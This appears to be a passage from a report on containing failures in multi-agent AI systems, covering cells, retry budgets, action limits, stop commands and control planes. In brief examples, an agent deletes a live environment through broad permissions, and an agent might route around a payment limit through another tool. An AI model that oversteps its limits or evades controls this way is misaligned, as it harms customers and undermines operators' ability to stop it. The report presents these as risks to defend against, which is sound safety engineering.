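AWS points out that cells also make testing more realistic, because each cell has a maximum size at which engineers can test it. If OpenAI had limited its clusters to a size it could reproduce for testing, the trial of its monitoring service would probably have revealed the overload.

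Cells require more infrastructure, special tools for running many copies, and a router. The router is the one part that all the cells share. AWS calls it a single point of failure and advises keeping complicated logic out of it. Smaller cells limit the damage further but give operators more copies to deploy and manage.

Cells also stop containing failures if one has a hidden dependency on another. AWS designs its regions to fail separately, but during the October 2025 outage, Redshift customers in every region could not run queries with a common type of login for about an hour and a half. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes this to a defect that made Redshift look up user groups through a service in Northern Virginia.

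For agents, a cell would be a separate orchestrator for each group of customers, with its own shared store, tool dispatcher and credentials. Separate credentials are essential, because a cell contains a mistake only if its agents cannot act outside it. Amazon's Kiro agent could delete a live environment because its permissions were broader than the engineers expected.

A run should also stay in one cell from start to finish. Suppose one of three cells is silently producing bad results, and every request passes through an orchestrator, a model router, a dispatcher and a store. If each layer picks a cell at random, a request avoids the bad one with probability $(2/3)^4$, or about 20%. If all four layers use the same cell, the probability is 67%. AWS uses this arithmetic for faults that health checks miss, and such faults are likely to be common in agent systems.

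Some tasks don't fit into a single cell. Reid and colleagues give the example of onboarding a new employee, where a personnel agent has to coordinate with an IT agent to set up accounts and a finance agent to set up pay. If each department has its own cell, this routine task spans three cells.

Separate orchestrators can also interfere with each other through the systems they share. SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), an article by Cisco executive Joe Vaccaro, describes a hypothetical database that slows down at night. One agent doubles its capacity, a second sees waste and starts consolidating it, and a third sends more traffic through it. The database is down within two minutes, and no agent has logged an error. Cisco sells monitoring tools, but the two programs that overwrote each other's work in the AWS outage interacted similarly. The remedy is probably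 to divide agents by what they act on instead of by function, so that a single orchestrator is responsible for everything done to that database.

Even well-separated cells often use the same model provider, so dividing the orchestrators doesn't contain an outage or a bad model update there.

### Limits on load and actions

An overloaded server should reject excess requests early and with little work, because accepting them and answering too late wastes its capacity. This is called load shedding. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* explains why demand may have to fall far below the level at which a service started crashing before the service can recover. If a service starts crashing at 11,000 requests a second and only 10% of its servers are still healthy, it may not recover until demand falls to about 1,000.

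Retry budgets limit the extra load that clients create by retrying. In Google's example, each process may retry 60 times a minute, after which it reports failure without trying again. Suppose that the 800 requests a second in the earlier example of a ten-second dip come from eight processes. They could add at most eight retries a second, so the load could grow by 1% instead of tripling. The highest safe load would rise from 333 requests a second to about 990, and the service would recover by itself. The drawback is that some requests fail when another attempt would have succeeded.

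The timing of retries also matters. Cyber Security News reports that when Google's Service Control restarted in June 2025, its copies all queried their database at once because they lacked the usual randomised delays. Dropping excess requests works best when operators decide which to drop first. During the October 2025 outage, AWS slowed background requests to Lambda, which runs short programs on demand, to leave capacity for requests that needed an immediate answer. Google warns that emergency code that rarely runs often doesn't work, and suggests regularly running a few servers near overload to exercise it.

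An agent system could give each run a single retry budget, shared by the orchestrator, the harness and the library that calls the model, so that their attempts don't multiply. A limit on actions per minute would cap $r$ in $H = N \cdot r \cdot t \cdot p$. A limit of 1,000 trades a minute would have held Knight Capital to about 45,000 trades instead of 4 million. But a rate limit would not have helped with the misdirected dispatcher in the earlier example, because those agents worked at their normal speed.

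A limit for a whole fleet needs a shared count. Google's quota checks enforce this kind of limit, and a bad policy reached every region within seconds because quotas had to apply worldwide. An operator could avoid the shared count by giving each cell a fixed part of the allowance, but a busy cell might then reach its limit while others had plenty left.

Rejecting an agent's request halfway through a task can do more harm than rejecting a page load. The customer may already have paid for an order that the agent can no longer place, so it is safer to turn away new tasks than to interrupt those in progress. An agent may also find a way around a limit. When a calculation tool failed in *OrchestraBench*, the agent did the sum itself, and an agent that has reached its payment limit might try another tool that moves money. The payment limit should therefore cover all money that leaves the account,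 whichever tool the agent uses.

Many companies have no automatic limit even on cost. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports a VentureBeat survey of 107 enterprises. About 30% relied on budget caps or throttling built into their platforms, and 25% had built their own gateways to intercept runaway agents. But 21% only looked at logs afterwards and could not stop an agent's spending in real time. The 21% figure has a standard error of about four percentage points. The survey did not test whether the companies' controls worked.

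### Emergency access and stop commands

Emergency access must not depend on the system that has failed. Facebook's engineers in 2021, OpenAI's in 2024 and Azure's automatic rollback in 2026 all lost the connection they needed for the repair. Cloudflare had the same weakness because it protects its own infrastructure with its own products. Only a handful of people could use its emergency route, which gave them few tools. The company has since created backup logins for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using them on 7 April 2026. Backup logins take time to maintain and practise, and they give attackers more routes to try.

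The equivalent for agents is a stop command that works without the orchestrator's cooperation. An operator can stop agents at several points:

| Method | Depends on | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the orchestrator to stop | The orchestrator | It may be the part that is faulty |
| Shut down the agents' processes | The hosting platform | The platform may restart them, and they may repeat their last action |
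| Withdraw their credentials | The dispatcher or credential store | Actions already under way may still finish |
| Block them at the bank or other outside service | Each outside service | Someone has to do this for every service |

Withdrawing credentials is probably the best first step, because it works whatever the model does next. It leaves tasks half-finished, so the operator also needs a record of what each agent had done. Shutting down the processes is not enough, as Mastouri and colleagues' restart tests showed.

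A faster stop command helps only if someone knows to use it. If a fault goes unnoticed for 13 hours, cutting the time needed to stop the agents from 30 minutes to one minute prevents less than 4% of the changes they make.

### Central control planes for agents

Large vendors now sell several of these measures as a single product. Microsoft introduced Agent 365, which it calls "the control plane for AI agents", in November 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) and made it generally available in May 2026 for $15 per user per month. Its registry covers Microsoft's own agents and those of partner companies, and a preview adds agents running on Amazon's and Google's clouds (Microsoft, 2026). According to IBM, such products can also check each action against a company's policies before it runs.

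The main gain is visibility, since a company can't stop an agent it doesn't know about. Microsoft's Agent 365 can find agents that employees have installed on their own computers. Microsoft also planned to show which cloud resources each of these agents could reach, which would help a company estimate the blast radius in advance, and to let companies start, stop and delete agents on other providers' clouds. In a study by IBM, which sells agent-management products, 94% of enterprises reported that the uncoordinated spread of AI was raising security risk and complexity.

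The risk is that the product becomes one more layer that every agent shares. If it only observes the agents, they keep running unwatched when it fails. If it has to approve each action, an outage either stops every agent or lets them all continue unchecked. Agent 365 does some of both. Its registry observes agents, and its network controls can block their connections.

By a rough estimate, a central check can still be worth having. In the earlier example, 1,000 agents made about 10,500 wrong irreversible changes a year through their own mistakes, and a half-hour dispatcher fault added 600. A central policy check that blocked a fifth of the agents' own mistakes would prevent 2,100 a year, so it would do more good than harm unless it caused four or more faults of that size a year. This estimate counts every change equally, so it would be misleading if a single fault could delete something that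 many customers share.

The balance also depends on what the control plane can do. If it can only refuse actions, its worst failures are stopping all the agents, possibly with tasks half finished, or letting every action through. If it also routes requests and holds credentials, it can send valid actions to the wrong place. IBM's list of control-plane functions includes routing requests and managing the agents' shared memory, so a fault in either could do more damage than one in a simple policy check. A company could buy the registry and the policy checks without handing over the routing.

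In the survey that Plumb reports, the median enterprise used three orchestration platforms, and only 15% used a single one. An agent built for one platform usually can't switch to another during an outage, so the platforms work more like cells than backups. A single control plane above them would remove some of that separation. Companies also share vendors. Microsoft's platforms appeared in 70% of the surveyed companies' systems, and a bad policy update from such a widely used vendor could reach many companies at once if the vendor did not release it in stages.

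Neither Microsoft's announcements nor the survey measures whether companies with a central control plane have fewer or smaller agent accidents. A buyer can at least decide in advance what should happen when the control plane fails. Cloudflare did this for each of its critical products. When the last good configuration is unavailable, some products let traffic through and others block it, depending on which does less harm. An agent could similarly keep reading documents under the last known policy while holding back payments and deletions until the control plane returns.
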